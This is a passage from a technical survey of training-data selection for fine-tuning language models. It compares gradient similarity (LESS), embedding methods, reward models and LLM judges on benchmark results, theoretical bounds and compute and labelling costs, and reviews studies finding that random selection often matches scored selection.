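Nayak and colleagues tested the premise about gradients more directly. They ranked about 198,000 pairs by closeness to a target set, using LESS gradients, RDS+ and GTR embeddings separately, each with round-robin selection. They divided each ranking into ten bands from nearest to farthest and trained a separate Llama-2-7B on the top 500 pairs from each band. They then tested the models on BBH, GSM8K, TydiQA, a coding test and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. If closeness tracks training value, scores should fall steadily from the nearest band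 to the farthest.

With LESS gradients, loss on the target set rose steadily with distance on all five tests. Distance measured with RDS+ or GTR embeddings was only weakly related to loss. The lowest loss came from the farthest RDS+ band on BBH and the farthest GTR band on MMLU-Pro.

This is good evidence that a gradient match predicts loss. However, Nayak and colleagues measured the loss on the same target examples that guided the selection, and only eight of those examples were for GSM8K. A model can get better at eight examples without improving as much on the rest of the task.

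Gradient distance predicted test scores less well than it predicted loss. It predicted scores well on four of the five tests, but a lower loss did not always bring a higher score. In the nearest band, pairs chosen with GTR embeddings produced better scores than those chosen with LESS on four tests, despite a much higher loss. When Nayak and colleagues divided the nearest band into ten smaller ones, gradient distance still predicted the loss, but the scores hardly differed. A developer could therefore use gradient distance to discard distant pairs, but would probably gain little from using it to choose among the closest.

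One possible reason is that the loss depends on the exact wording and format of the target responses, while a test usually scores only the final answer. A model that learns to answer in the target set's style can lower its loss without solving more problems.

### Larger budgets and a different pool

Nayak and colleagues next varied the budget from 500 to 10,000 pairs. With round-robin selection, LESS gave the lowest loss on the target set at every budget. It scored best on BBH, TydiQA and MMLU-Pro, while RDS+ was best on GSM8K. Random selection was a weak baseline at small budgets but often caught up at larger ones, as it did on the coding test.

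They then kept the LESS gradients and varied the selection rule. Round-robin did best at small budgets, and optimal transport and KNN-KDE did better at large ones. The top-scores rule did worst on three of the five tests, perhaps because it selected data suited to only some of the target examples. Since Xia and colleagues used that rule, their results may understate how useful LESS gradients can be.

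Many of these patterns disappeared when the data was selected from a different pool, Dolci Instruct. Gradient distance still predicted loss, but RDS+ and GTR embeddings matched or beat LESS on test scores, and no selection rule was consistently better at a given budget. Gradient distance also predicted scores less consistently for newer models, which had trained on much more text. In some settings, no selection method produced a better model than the one before fine-tuning.

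The gradients could sometimes come from a smaller or different model than the one being trained. On three of the five tests, gradients from Llama-3.2-3B selected better data for Llama-2-7B than its own gradients did. SmolLM models with 135 million parameters matched or beat random selection on every test, but the slightly larger Pythia-160M often did no better than random.

### Two bounds on what selection can achieve

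Nayak and colleagues treat all these rules as ways to bring the chosen set close to the target set. They measure closeness by the 1-Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the points of one set must move to form the other. For example, if one set has points at 0 and 2 and the other has points at 1 and 5, one point moves by 1 and the other by 3, so the distance is their average, 2.

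Their first bound says that the loss on the test cannot exceed the sum of five things:

- the distance between the chosen set and the target set
- the distance between the target set and the test
- the training loss on the chosen set
- an allowance for the limited number of examples
- the combined loss of the best available model on the chosen set, the target set and the test

Choosing closer pairs lowers this upper bound. But a set of close pairs can still be noisy, which raises the training loss, and no selection rule can compensate for a target set that represents the test data poorly.

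The second bound limits how much better the closest possible set can be than a random set of the same size, but it doesn't guarantee that the closest set is better. The limit falls as the budget grows, which agrees with the experiments.

Language models do not meet the assumptions behind either bound. The first bound assumes that the loss has a maximum and behaves like a distance between two numbers, but a language model's loss grows without limit as the probability of the right token approaches zero. This bound also requires a target set whose size grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and LESS uses 8,192 dimensions for each pair at each checkpoint. The second bound assumes that the training loss is bowl-shaped and that training reaches its single lowest point.

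The rate in the second bound is also too slow to explain the results. Its leading term is proportional to

$$B^{-1/d}$$

where B is the budget and d is the number of dimensions. With d = 8,192, raising the budget from 500 to 10,000 reduces this term by only 0.04%. Nayak and colleagues point out that the gradients may effectively occupy far fewer dimensions, which would speed it up. There is also a simpler explanation for the shrinking gains. The closest pairs enter the set first, so each increase in the budget adds pairs that are less relevant.

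### Why LESS won in 2024 and lost in 2025

In the 2024 experiments by Xia and colleagues, representation similarity did worse than random selection on all three tests. It scored 45.0 on MMLU, 46.8 on TydiQA and 36.7 on BBH, between 5 and 9 points below LESS. A year later, a version of representation similarity beat LESS in an experiment that differed from the first in almost every respect.

| | Xia and colleagues, 2024 | Ivison and colleagues, 2025 |
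|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Last token's hidden state | Weighted average over all tokens |
| Selection rule | Top scores | Round-robin |
| Pool | 270,000 pairs from four datasets | 200,000 pairs from a wider mixture, including code and chat |
| Training | LoRA | All parameters |
| Tests | 3 | 7 |

The weighted average explains only a small part of the reversal. Ivison and colleagues' version that uses the last token's hidden state instead of the weighted average scored 45.4, one point below RDS+ but still above LESS at 44.2. The selection rule probably matters more, since the top-scores rule did badly in Nayak and colleagues' experiments and can leave parts of a target set without suitable pairs.

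The choice of tests also contributed. On the three tests used in 2024, LESS still led RDS+ in 2025, averaging 48.7 against 47.3. This lead came from TydiQA, where LESS also did best in the experiments by Nayak and colleagues. RDS+ led overall because of the added tests, especially coding.

In 2025, LESS still beat balanced random selection on six of seven tests. Representation similarity changed more, going from worse than random to better. No experiment varied the embedding, rule, pool and training separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

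### Compressed representations

Shu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* that embeddings contain a lot of redundant information. They replaced every number in the pool's embeddings with its sign, +1 or −1, and used these to select data for GSM8K. The model trained on that data scored 87.72, compared with 87.64 when they used the full embeddings for selection.

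CRDS-R, one of two versions of the CRDS method, takes hidden states from several of the model's last layers and compresses each with a random projection, as LESS does with gradients. It then joins the results into an embedding no longer than the original.

CRDS-W whitens the embeddings by subtracting their average, then rotating and rescaling them so that their dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Without whitening, a few large components that most embeddings share make all texts look alike. For example, the embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

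Shu and colleagues selected from 2 million pairs used to train Ling-mini-2.0, a model with 16 billion parameters. The table shows averages over four tests and five runs. Training on the full pool gave a score of 83.25.

| Method | 70,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 82.58 | 82.55 |
| RDS+ | 82.60 | 82.28 |
| CRDS-R | 83.26 | 83.31 |
| CRDS-W | 83.96 | 83.86 |

CRDS-W beat random selection by 1.3 to 1.4 points, but RDS+ no longer had the advantage it showed on the Tülu pools. The comparison did not include LESS. According to the published description, the pool is also compared with the test questions themselves. If the experiments did this, the three similarity methods had an advantage over random selection that a developer would not normally have.

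### Predicted and actual influence

The experiments above measure the effect of whole training sets. Researchers have also removed single examples and retrained the model to check whether a gradient-based score matches each example's effect.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, removed one example from one training step, let the rest of the training proceed as before and measured how much the loss on a target example changed. The usual first-order estimate of this change is

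$$\eta_s \, \nabla \ell(z'; \theta_T)^{\top} \left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_t H_t)\right] \nabla \ell(z; \theta_s)$$

where s is the step that used the example z, T marks the end of training, I is the identity matrix and Hₜ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at step t. The product in brackets carries the change through the later steps. Without it, the formula is an inner product of two gradients, much like TracIn's.

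The estimate assumes plain gradient steps. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW, a variant of Adam, and compared both estimates with the true effects. The table gives the range of rank correlations across learning rates, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Model and data | Type of training | Plain gradient steps | AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two small networks, handwritten digits | Image classification | 0.02–0.72 | 0.09–0.79 |
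| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | Continued pretraining | 0.37–0.48 | 0.73–0.84 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Alpaca | Instruction tuning | 0.16–0.33 | 0.28–0.67 |

The estimates were least accurate at high learning rates, where the linear approximation is poorest. For Llama, the AdamW correlation was 0.67 at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ but 0.28 at 6 × 10⁻⁶. Ivison et al. and Nayak et al. fine-tuned with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, so estimates for their training runs might be even less accurate. Estimates were also worse for examples used early in training, because the errors build up over the remaining steps.

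A weak correlation can still be useful for selection. If scores and true effects follow bell curves, the average effect of the top 5% of pairs by score is about 0.6 standard deviations above the pool average when the correlation is 0.28, and about 1.4 above when it is 0.67. LESS uses Adam updates but leaves out the product in brackets, so neither column of the table describes it exactly.

Deng and colleagues also used the scores to select data. At each training step they drew a random batch of candidates, estimated each one's effect a few steps ahead and trained on the best. This matched or beat selecting the data in advance with estimates from a full training run. For Llama, they looked only two steps ahead and measured loss, not task accuracy.

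### Tracing made-up facts

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, which showed how averaging over tokens can hide the informative ones, also concerns fine-tuning. In its experiments, Qwen3.5-4B learned made-up facts through LoRA training, such as the value that a newly invented function always returns. Because the facts were made up, the relevant documents were known. If N documents taught a fact, a method's score was the share of them it ranked in its top N.

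Documents were harder to find when many of them taught the same fact. TRAK, which adjusts the gradients for the curvature of the loss, found about 90% of them when one document taught each fact and less than 10% when fifty did. EK-FAC, which approximates the curvature differently, fell from 70% to 45%. Irrelevant documents that copied the question's format reduced TRAK's result to nearly zero. Plain gradient similarity never reached 35%, and comparing last-token hidden states also did badly.

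BM25, a word-matching method, did well because the invented names are distinctive. It has trailed gradient methods elsewhere, including on the benchmark DATE-LM.

Changing the loss and keeping only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. The changes also helped when the researchers removed the highest-scoring documents from a public dataset of facts and retrained. Accuracy then fell by 23% instead of 7% for a plain inner product, and by 46% instead of 30% for EK-FAC. LESS might benefit from similar changes, but finding the documents behind a one-word fact is different from finding pairs that teach a skill.

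### Influence functions in pretraining

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) studied pretraining rather than fine-tuning. They trained GPT-2-style models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, then retrained them without the sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept the questions that only the first model got right, and counted how many of the ten most influential sentences for each question contained the removed pattern or fact.

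The three gradient methods had a success rate of up to 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives such as "himself". BM25, which matches words, found the reflexives perfectly. For facts, the gradient methods' success rate was at most 35% with one corpus and 26% with Wikipedia. These rates are all far better than chance, since the methods searched about 5 million sentences. K-FAC, which approximates the curvature of the loss, was the most consistent of the three, and plain gradient similarity was the weakest.

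Many of the remaining sentences were related to the question. With K-FAC and the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned only one of its two names, and 19% mentioned both. This may partly be because the names appeared separately in the training data far more often than together. Removing the sentences that supported a fact lowered accuracy on facts by only 3 to 4 points, so the models could get many of the answers without them.

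About 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to dividing each gradient by its size, which gives a single mention of a name more weight in a very short text. LESS also divides gradients this way.

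## What each method costs

The argument for selecting by score also assumes that the gain over random selection exceeds the cost of scoring. To test this, a developer has to measure the costs of scoring and training in the same units.

A pool of 270,000 pairs, the size Xia and colleagues used for LESS, contains 135 million tokens if each pair has 500 tokens.

### Counting operations

A model with N parameters needs about 2N arithmetic operations to process one token, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. A training step needs about 6N per token: 2N for the forward pass, which computes the loss, and 4N for the backward pass, which computes the gradient. Ivison and colleagues use this rule for their cost estimates. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (Yin and Rush, 2024) gives a more detailed count for Llama-2-7B, and its training figure is 12% higher.

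| Task | Calculation | Operations | Epochs of training a 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a 7B model on the whole pool once | 6 × 7 billion × 135 million | 5.7 × 10¹⁸ | 1 |
| Score the pool with an 8B reward model | 2 × 8 billion × 135 million | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | 0.4 |
| LESS warm-up (four epochs on 5% of the pool) | 0.2 × one epoch | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 0.2 |
| LESS gradients at four checkpoints | 4 × one epoch | 22.7 × 10¹⁸ | 4 |

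LESS therefore takes about as much computation as four epochs of training on the whole pool. Training for four epochs on the selected 5% takes as much as a fifth of an epoch on the whole pool, so selecting the data takes 21 times as much computation as training on it.

With LoRA, the backward pass doesn't need gradients for the frozen weights, so a training step drops to about 4N. LESS still takes about as much compute as four epochs of LoRA training, but the reward model's compute rises from 0.4 to nearly 0.6 of an epoch because each epoch now takes less.

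### LESS's 48 hours and 17.7 GB

Xia and colleagues report that the warm-up took 6 hours and the gradients took 48 hours on a single Nvidia A100 chip. The 48 hours are believable, since 22.7 × 10¹⁸ operations in that time is about 130 trillion per second, roughly 40% of the chip's maximum. Operation counts are only a rough guide to time, though. Based on those counts, the gradients should have taken 20 times as long as the warm-up, but they took 8 times as long.

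The storage figure follows directly from the method. LESS keeps 8,192 numbers for each pair at each checkpoint, with 2 bytes per number:

$$270{,}000 \times 8{,}192 \times 4 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 17.7 \text{ GB}$$

Without the random projection, each update would have 135 million numbers and the store would take up about 290 terabytes.

The 54 hours for LESS would cost $130 to $160 at H100 rental prices, and the older A100s are usually cheaper to rent. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts the cost of training on eight H100s at $690 for a 29-hour run and $210 for an 11-hour run, which is $2.40 to $3 per chip per hour.

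A reward model costs about a tenth as much. Ivison and colleagues needed 87 H100 hours to embed the 4.8 million pairs in the Tülu 3 pool. At the same speed, a reward model would score 270,000 pairs in about 5 hours, for $12 to $15. They also needed about half an hour on one H100 to train on 10,000 pairs for two epochs. At that rate, training on all 270,000 pairs would take about 13.5 hours and cost $32 to $40. A developer with a 7B model and one target would pay several times more for LESS than for training on all the pairs.

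Another team measured gaps of roughly the same size. *Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay* (2026) timed several methods on the same pools. On maths data, LESS took 4.0 GPU-hours, QuRating (a trained quality rater, used much like a reward model) took 0.8, and computing each pair's perplexity took 0.3. On code, the figures were 3.5, 0.2 and 0.2. LESS therefore used 13 to 18 times as many GPU-hours as perplexity, which needs one forward pass. The rule of thumb predicts a factor of about 13 with four checkpoints.

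### The bill for an LLM judge

Companies that sell access to judges charge by the token, with separate prices for input and output. The input for every pair includes the rubric. With a 300-token rubric, each request has 800 input tokens, for a total of 216 million across the pool.

Finout's *Anthropic API Pricing at a Glance* (2026) lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 and $10. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna costs $0.20 and $1.20, according to the OpenAI forum post *Sol now costs over 20% less* (2026). The table gives the cost of scoring the whole pool.

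| Judge | Reply of 10 tokens (a rating) | Reply of 200 tokens (a rating and reasons) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $23 | $49 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $46 | $108 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $459 | $972 |

Asking the judge for reasons roughly doubles the bill, because output tokens cost five or six times as much as input tokens. Asking it to compare two responses in both orders would also at least double the bill. But Anthropic halves its prices for requests that don't need an immediate response, and data selection usually doesn't need one.

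A detailed rubric with worked examples might have 2,000 tokens instead of 300. Reading it 270,000 times at Sonnet 5.5's full price would cost $1,080. If the rubric comes first in every prompt, the provider can store its processed form and reuse it. Anthropic charges $0.10 per million reused tokens, which cuts the cost to $54.

Reported costs are in the same range. *How2Everything* (2026) reports spending about $15 to have GPT-5 judge 7,000 examples, which would be about $580 for 270,000 at the same rate. *Our Own Jev* (2026) estimates that a judge would take $1,000 and 73 hours to label 148,000 coding sessions, which are much longer than ordinary pairs.

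### Costs that recur

With LESS, the developer runs the warm-up and computes the pool's gradients only once. Each new target then requires computing gradients only for its own examples and comparing them with the stored ones, which took Xia and colleagues less than a minute. If the developer adds pairs to the pool, those pairs need gradients at all four checkpoints, but the old gradients remain usable. The developer still has to train a new model for each target.

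Scores from a reward model or judge don't depend on a target set, so a new target requires no new scoring, but the ranking isn't tailored to that target. A developer can tailor a judge's scores by describing the target in the rubric, but then has to score the whole pool again.

*Our Own Jev* reports that LLM judges also make relabelling a regular expense, because labels go out of date as the judge, the prompt and the categories change. It replaces the judge with a small model that picks from fixed answers in one forward pass.

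### Yin and Rush's budget

Yin and Rush studied whether selection is worth its computing cost. Most earlier papers fixed the number of training pairs and treated scoring as free. Yin and Rush fixed the total:

$$C_T(S) + \sum_{x \in D} C_v(x) \le K$$

Here C_T(S) is the compute needed to train on the chosen set S, C_v(x) is the compute needed to score pair x, and K is the total compute budget. The sum covers the whole pool D because a method has to score each pair before rejecting it.

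Suppose the compute budget K is just enough to train a 7B model for one epoch on all 270,000 pairs. Scoring the pairs with the 8B reward model first leaves enough to train on about 167,000 of them. Scoring with an embedding model of 220 million parameters uses 1% of the budget and leaves enough for 267,000. LESS uses four times the budget before training starts.

To predict results, Yin and Rush fit a curve to the trained models' scores:

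$$P(k) = P_0 + (\bar{P} - P_0)\left(1 - e^{-\lambda \, C(k)/C(|D|)}\right)$$

P₀ is the model's score before training, P̄ is the highest score it can reach, C(k) is the compute needed to score the pool and train on k pairs, and C(|D|) is the compute needed to train on the whole pool. The constant λ measures how efficiently a method uses compute to improve the score. If a developer uses a tenth of C(|D|), a method with λ = 5 achieves 39% of the possible gain, and one with λ = 10 achieves 63%. A method that needs a lot of compute for scoring must have a high λ to make up for it.

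The curve rests on two strong assumptions: each further pair adds less than the one before, and every method reaches the same ceiling after one epoch on the full pool. The second rules out the possibility that some pairs make the model worse, which is a main reason for selecting data. In the original LESS experiments, training on 5% of the pool beat training on the full pool in five of nine comparisons. Because C(k) includes the compute used for scoring, the formula also, oddly, predicts a score above P₀ even if the developer scores the pool and then trains on nothing.

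The experiments don't depend on the curve. Yin and Rush trained more than 600 models, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, for one epoch each. Each model was trained on between 2.5% and 100% of a pool much like the one used for LESS. They compared random selection, BM25 word matching, a small embedding model, perplexity and LESS, and tested the trained models on MMLU, BBH and IFEval. They always used a 7B model to compute the perplexity and LESS scores.

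LESS did best when only training compute was counted. When selection compute was included, BM25 and embeddings were the better choice for 7B and 13B models. LESS and perplexity overtook them only when the trained model had 70B parameters and the selected set was more than about 5% of the data.

From the curves for the 7B and 13B models, Yin and Rush estimate that gradient selection becomes worthwhile when the trained model is about ten times the size of the selecting model, and perplexity selection when it is about five times the size. Their experiments with the 70B model support the first ratio, but they didn't train a model near 35 billion parameters to check the second. A large ratio is plausible because an epoch on the example pool takes ten times as much compute for a 70B model as for a 7B one, so the compute for LESS falls from the equivalent of 4.2 training epochs to 0.4.

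Their accounting may even understate the compute LESS needs. They estimate 8.3 × 10¹⁸ operations for a pool of 95.7 million tokens, or about 1.8 epochs, by scaling up the warm-up's operations using the reported times of 6 and 48 hours. Counting four full passes instead gives 4.2 epochs.

LESS is more efficient when its compute is spread over several targets. With a 7B model on MMLU, it matched the most efficient methods at 10 targets and beat them at 20. With a 13B model, it beat them at 10 targets on MMLU and at 5 on IFEval. These are a lot of separate models for most developers. *Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026) proposes a gradient method called TACS that used 69% less compute than LESS for four pools and three targets. On one of the pools, TACS did about as well as LESS on MMLU and TydiQA, but on BBH it scored 46.1, compared with 46.2 for random selection.

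Yin and Rush did not test LLM judges or reward models. Scoring with a reward model takes about as much compute as measuring perplexity with a model of the same size, but we can't infer from this how much the scores improve the selected data.

Scoring can also become more worthwhile as the training set grows. Ivison and colleagues found that RDS+, the embedding method that did well on their pools, was worth the extra computation only when they selected about 326,000 or more of 5.8 million pairs. Scoring that pool once with a 7B model takes about 97 times as much computation as training for two epochs on 10,000 pairs, but only 3 times as much as training for two epochs on 326,000. Their published formula seems to count the scoring pass twice, so RDS+ may become worthwhile with somewhat fewer selected pairs than they estimate.

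### Cheaper gradients

*QLESS* stores the gradients with fewer bits. In the method that Ananta, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2025) describe, software finds the largest absolute value S in a compressed gradient g and replaces each entry with a whole number:

$$q_m = \text{round}\!\left(\alpha \, \frac{g_m}{S}\right) \qquad \alpha = 2^{b-1} - 1$$

where b is the number of bits. With 8 bits, α is 127, and the gradient (0.5, −1, 0.2) becomes (64, −127, 25). The direction hardly changes, and LESS needs only the direction. With 1 bit, the published formula gives α = 0 and turns every entry into zero, so the software presumably keeps just the sign of each entry.

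The store shrinks from 16.54 GB (about the same as the 17.7 GB above, in slightly larger units) to 1.03 GB. Ananta and colleagues averaged the results for five models on MMLU, BBH and TydiQA.

| Stored gradients | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (random 5%) | 59.17 |
| 16 bits (LESS) | 61.33 |
| 8 bits | 61.30 |
| 4 bits | 60.99 |
| 2 bits | 60.31 |
| 1 bit | 61.30 |

Two bits did worse than one, and rounding may explain why. With 2 bits, α is 1, so any entry smaller than half the largest rounds to zero. If the 8,192 entries follow a bell curve, about 95% of them become zero, while the 1-bit version keeps every sign. But the differences are small, and for Llama-3.1-8B the scores varied by about 2 points between runs.

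QLESS saves disk space but almost no computing time, because it still has to calculate each gradient before compressing it. For 270,000 pairs, the saving hardly matters. For 5.8 million, it would cut storage from 380 GB to 24 GB, but calculating the gradients would still be too expensive for most developers.

Using fewer checkpoints or a smaller selecting model reduces the computation. In the LESS experiments, using one checkpoint instead of four took about a quarter of the gradient computation and kept a little over half the gain over random selection. A 1B model would cut the computation to a seventh, but small models sometimes choose poor data for models from another family.

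*Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes IProX, a way to build a small proxy model whose gradients resemble those of the model being trained. A 1.5B proxy selected better data for Qwen3-4B than the ready-made Qwen3-1.7B did. For a 3B Llama model, the proxy reduced the computation by more than half. That is useful, but far from the tenfold difference in size that Yin and Rush's results suggest is needed.

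Embedding-based selection still works well with a small selector model. Ivison and colleagues used RDS+ to choose data for eight models, and the average score was 61.9 with a 1.5B selector, 63.0 with a 7B selector and 62.5 with a 70B selector.

### Cheaper judges

The cost of judging grows in proportion to the amount of text, which makes it prohibitively expensive for very large collections. *LittleLearner* (2026) estimates that labelling all of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, with a Gemini Flash model would cost about $46 million. *LittleLearner* instead used a judge to label a sample and trained classifiers on those labels to label the rest, much as Deita trained its scorers on ChatGPT's ratings.

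*How2Everything* trained an 8B judge on 73,000 verdicts from GPT-5. At the rate the paper reports, those verdicts would have cost about $160. The small judge agreed with GPT-5 on 90.5% of a test set but with the majority of human raters on only 80.5%, so checking it only against GPT-5 would overestimate its accuracy.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, avoid generating text altogether. They call the approach Representation-as-a-Judge. A small model may write poor verdicts, they argue, and still have the information for a good verdict in its hidden states. Their method works as follows:

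1. DeepSeek-V3, a large model, rates a sample of responses from 1 to 5 on each of five aspects, such as logic and factual accuracy.
2. A small model such as Qwen3-1.7B reads the same evaluation prompts, and software records the hidden states in each layer.
3. Software condenses the states, typically by averaging over the tokens and keeping the 50 directions in which they vary most.
4. A simple classifier learns to predict the large judge's rating from those numbers.

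The classifiers typically needed fewer than 100 labels for each rating. They were mediocre at predicting the exact rating but much better at separating high ratings (4 or 5) from low ones. With Qwen3-1.7B on the maths sets GSM8K and MATH, they scored between 72 and 93 on F1, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 100. Some of these test sets were tiny, such as the one for fluency on GSM8K, which had about 17 responses.

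Li and colleagues then used the classifiers to filter solutions written by Llama-3-8B and trained Llama-2-7B on the top-ranked ones. The results were close to those from filtering with DeepSeek-V3's own ratings, and both filters generally beat random selection.

The classifiers do worse on new kinds of data. When they were trained on GSM8K and rated MATH, or the reverse, F1 fell to between 24 and 63. Li and colleagues describe these scores as comparable to the original results, but their own figures contradict this. Developers will probably need to buy new labels for each kind of data.

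The method also takes more compute than it appears to, because each of the five aspects requires a separate pass over every pair, with its own prompt. With 800 tokens per prompt, the 1.7B model needs about 3.7 × 10¹⁸ operations for the example pool. That is more than an 8B reward model needs, so the method saves money only compared with a large judge.

A developer can instead run a cheap classifier on everything and send only the uncertain cases to an LLM judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that this cut costs but improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) replaces the judge with 80 small programs. The programs labelled 20,000 preference pairs for about a fiftieth of GPT-4's price, and a reward model trained on those labels reached 92.2% accuracy on one of the two test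 sets from the same sources.

### Target sets and human checks

Gradient similarity needs a target set, which someone has to write. Researchers usually borrow the examples that come with a benchmark, so their papers don't include the work of writing one. The target sets that Ivison and colleagues used had between 8 examples (GSM8K) and 500 (SQuAD). Yin and Rush found that just over 50 examples were enough for BM25 and embeddings.

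A developer with an unusual task has no existing benchmark to take examples from. If an expert earning $30 an hour needs 15 minutes to write and check each example, fifty examples cost $375, more than twice the computing bill for LESS. Each new target needs its own set. The developer also needs separate test examples to check whether the selection worked.

Judges and reward models need people to check their scores. *DKL* (2026) used Llama 3.1 70B to rate question-answer pairs from 1 to 10 and kept only those rated 10. This threshold, the strictest possible, removed only about 71% of the pairs that people had identified as ill-formed, and detecting the rest required the human labels.

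To estimate a judge's accuracy to within 5 percentage points, a developer needs people to check about 400 randomly chosen pairs. At two minutes each and $30 an hour, that takes 13 hours and costs $400. Haiku 5.5 can score the entire pool for $23, so with a judge this cheap, nearly all the money goes to checking its accuracy.

The table compares the three methods on the example pool of 270,000 pairs.

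| | LLM judge | Reward model (8B) | Gradient similarity (LESS, 7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 216 million input tokens, plus replies | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations | 23.8 × 10¹⁸ operations |
| Approximate bill for scoring | $23 to $972, half that if it can wait | $12 to $15 | $130 to $160 |
| Storage | Scores only | Scores only | 17.7 GB, or about 1 GB with QLESS |
| New target | Nothing, unless the rubric changes | Nothing | A new target set and under a minute of computing |
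| New pairs in the pool | Score the new pairs | Score the new pairs | Compute their gradients at four checkpoints |
| Human work | Writing the rubric and checking a sample | Checking a sample | Writing the target set |
| Main way to save | Train a small model on the judge's ratings | Use a smaller reward model | Use a smaller selecting model or fewer checkpoints |

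## Whether selecting by score beats selecting at random

Scoring pairs is only worthwhile if it produces better models than random selection does. For that, better answers must be more useful for training, and the values of individual pairs must add up over a set. Nobody can check either premise by reading the pairs. In 2024, two teams tested existing scoring methods on more pools, budgets and benchmarks than the original papers covered, and random selection performed well against them in both studies.

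### Five random draws from a million pairs

In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024; not the Xia team that developed LESS) tested six selection methods on two large pools. OpenHermes 2.5 has more than a million pairs from 16 sources, and WildChat has about 440,000 English conversations between people and ChatGPT. The team selected 10,000 pairs with each method, trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B on them, and compared the results with five random draws of the same size.

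They left out external judges such as ChatGPT because of the cost, and they didn't test a reward model. The six methods were:

- LESS, which matches gradients.
- SelectIT, the closest of the six to an LLM judge. The model rates each pair from 1 to 5 under several versions of the prompt, and pairs lose marks if the ratings vary.
- IFD (instruction-following difficulty), which divides the loss on the response given the instruction by the loss on the response alone. A high ratio means that the instruction hardly helps the model predict the response.
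- Cross-entropy, which adds up the loss over all the tokens and so favours long responses.
- DiverseEvol, which repeatedly adds the pairs whose embeddings are farthest from those already chosen.
- ZIP, which looks for a set that a compression program can't shrink much, because repetitive text compresses well.

The table shows averages over tests of reasoning, maths, coding, knowledge and instruction following.

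| Selection | Llama-3, OpenHermes | Qwen2, OpenHermes | Llama-3, WildChat | Qwen2, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five random draws | 51.6–54.0 | 57.0–59.3 | 52.8–54.4 | 58.5–59.6 |
| LESS | 50.8 | 55.5 | 53.5 | 53.8 |
| SelectIT | 51.8 | 58.0 | 51.2 | 58.7 |
| IFD | 48.7 | 55.1 | 53.1 | 57.4 |
| Cross-entropy | 47.6 | 54.0 | 54.1 | 60.4 |
| DiverseEvol | 53.5 | 59.6 | 52.1 | 59.7 |
| ZIP | 52.9 | 58.8 | 54.6 | 60.5 |
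| Whole pool | 57.2 | 59.7 | 54.6 | 61.7 |

Of the 24 results for the six methods, 5 beat the best of the five random draws and 10 fell below the worst. If the methods were no different from random selection, we would expect about 4 of each. ZIP did best, at 0.8 points above the random average, and SelectIT scored 1.0 point below it.

The team also ran significance tests, and every p-value was at least 0.30. These tests add little, because they seem to have pooled scores from different benchmarks. Qwen2 trained on randomly selected data scores about 82% on GSM8K and about 36% on the strict version of IFEval, so a real gain of two points would be hard to detect among differences that large.

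LESS is meant to select data for a specific task, but its target set here was 1,000 random pairs from the pool, which resemble the pool as a whole. Its result is therefore weak evidence about how well it works in its intended use.

### Four methods across four datasets

Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, tested Deita, Cherry (which ranks pairs by IFD), AlpaGasus's method with GPT-3.5 as the judge, and choosing the longest responses. They didn't test a gradient method or a conventional reward model. They selected 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 pairs from four datasets of 15,000 to 196,000 pairs and trained LLaMA-7B on each selection.

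The best method changed with almost every variable in the study. On the Dolly dataset, Cherry was the best method with 5,000 pairs and the worst with 10,000. Random selection came last on MMLU but was competitive on the average of seven tests of the same kind. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can recognise the response that follows an instruction, training on the full dataset beat training on any selected subset. Results on AlpacaEval and IFEval, two popular tests of instruction following, were barely correlated at the smallest selection size and tended to be negatively correlated at the largest.

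Only Deita consistently beat random selection, and only on AlpacaEval. GPT-4 judges that test and may share some of the preferences that Deita's scorer learned from ChatGPT. Deita's lead also shrank by nearly 15% when the number of selected pairs rose from 5,000 to 10,000. Scoring Alpaca cost $34 with Deita and $111 with Cherry, compared with $16 for training on the whole dataset.

An experiment by Diddee and Ippolito suggests that the scores contain useful information. They drew a second kind of random sample, using only pairs that none of the methods had picked, and models trained on it did worse than the other models in most tests. The pairs the methods choose are therefore better than the ones they reject, but an ordinary random sample also includes some of the good pairs, and this often seems to be enough to match the methods' results.

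### Scores compared with results for whole datasets

Two later projects instead scored whole datasets, trained a separate model on each one, and calculated how well the scores predicted the models' results.

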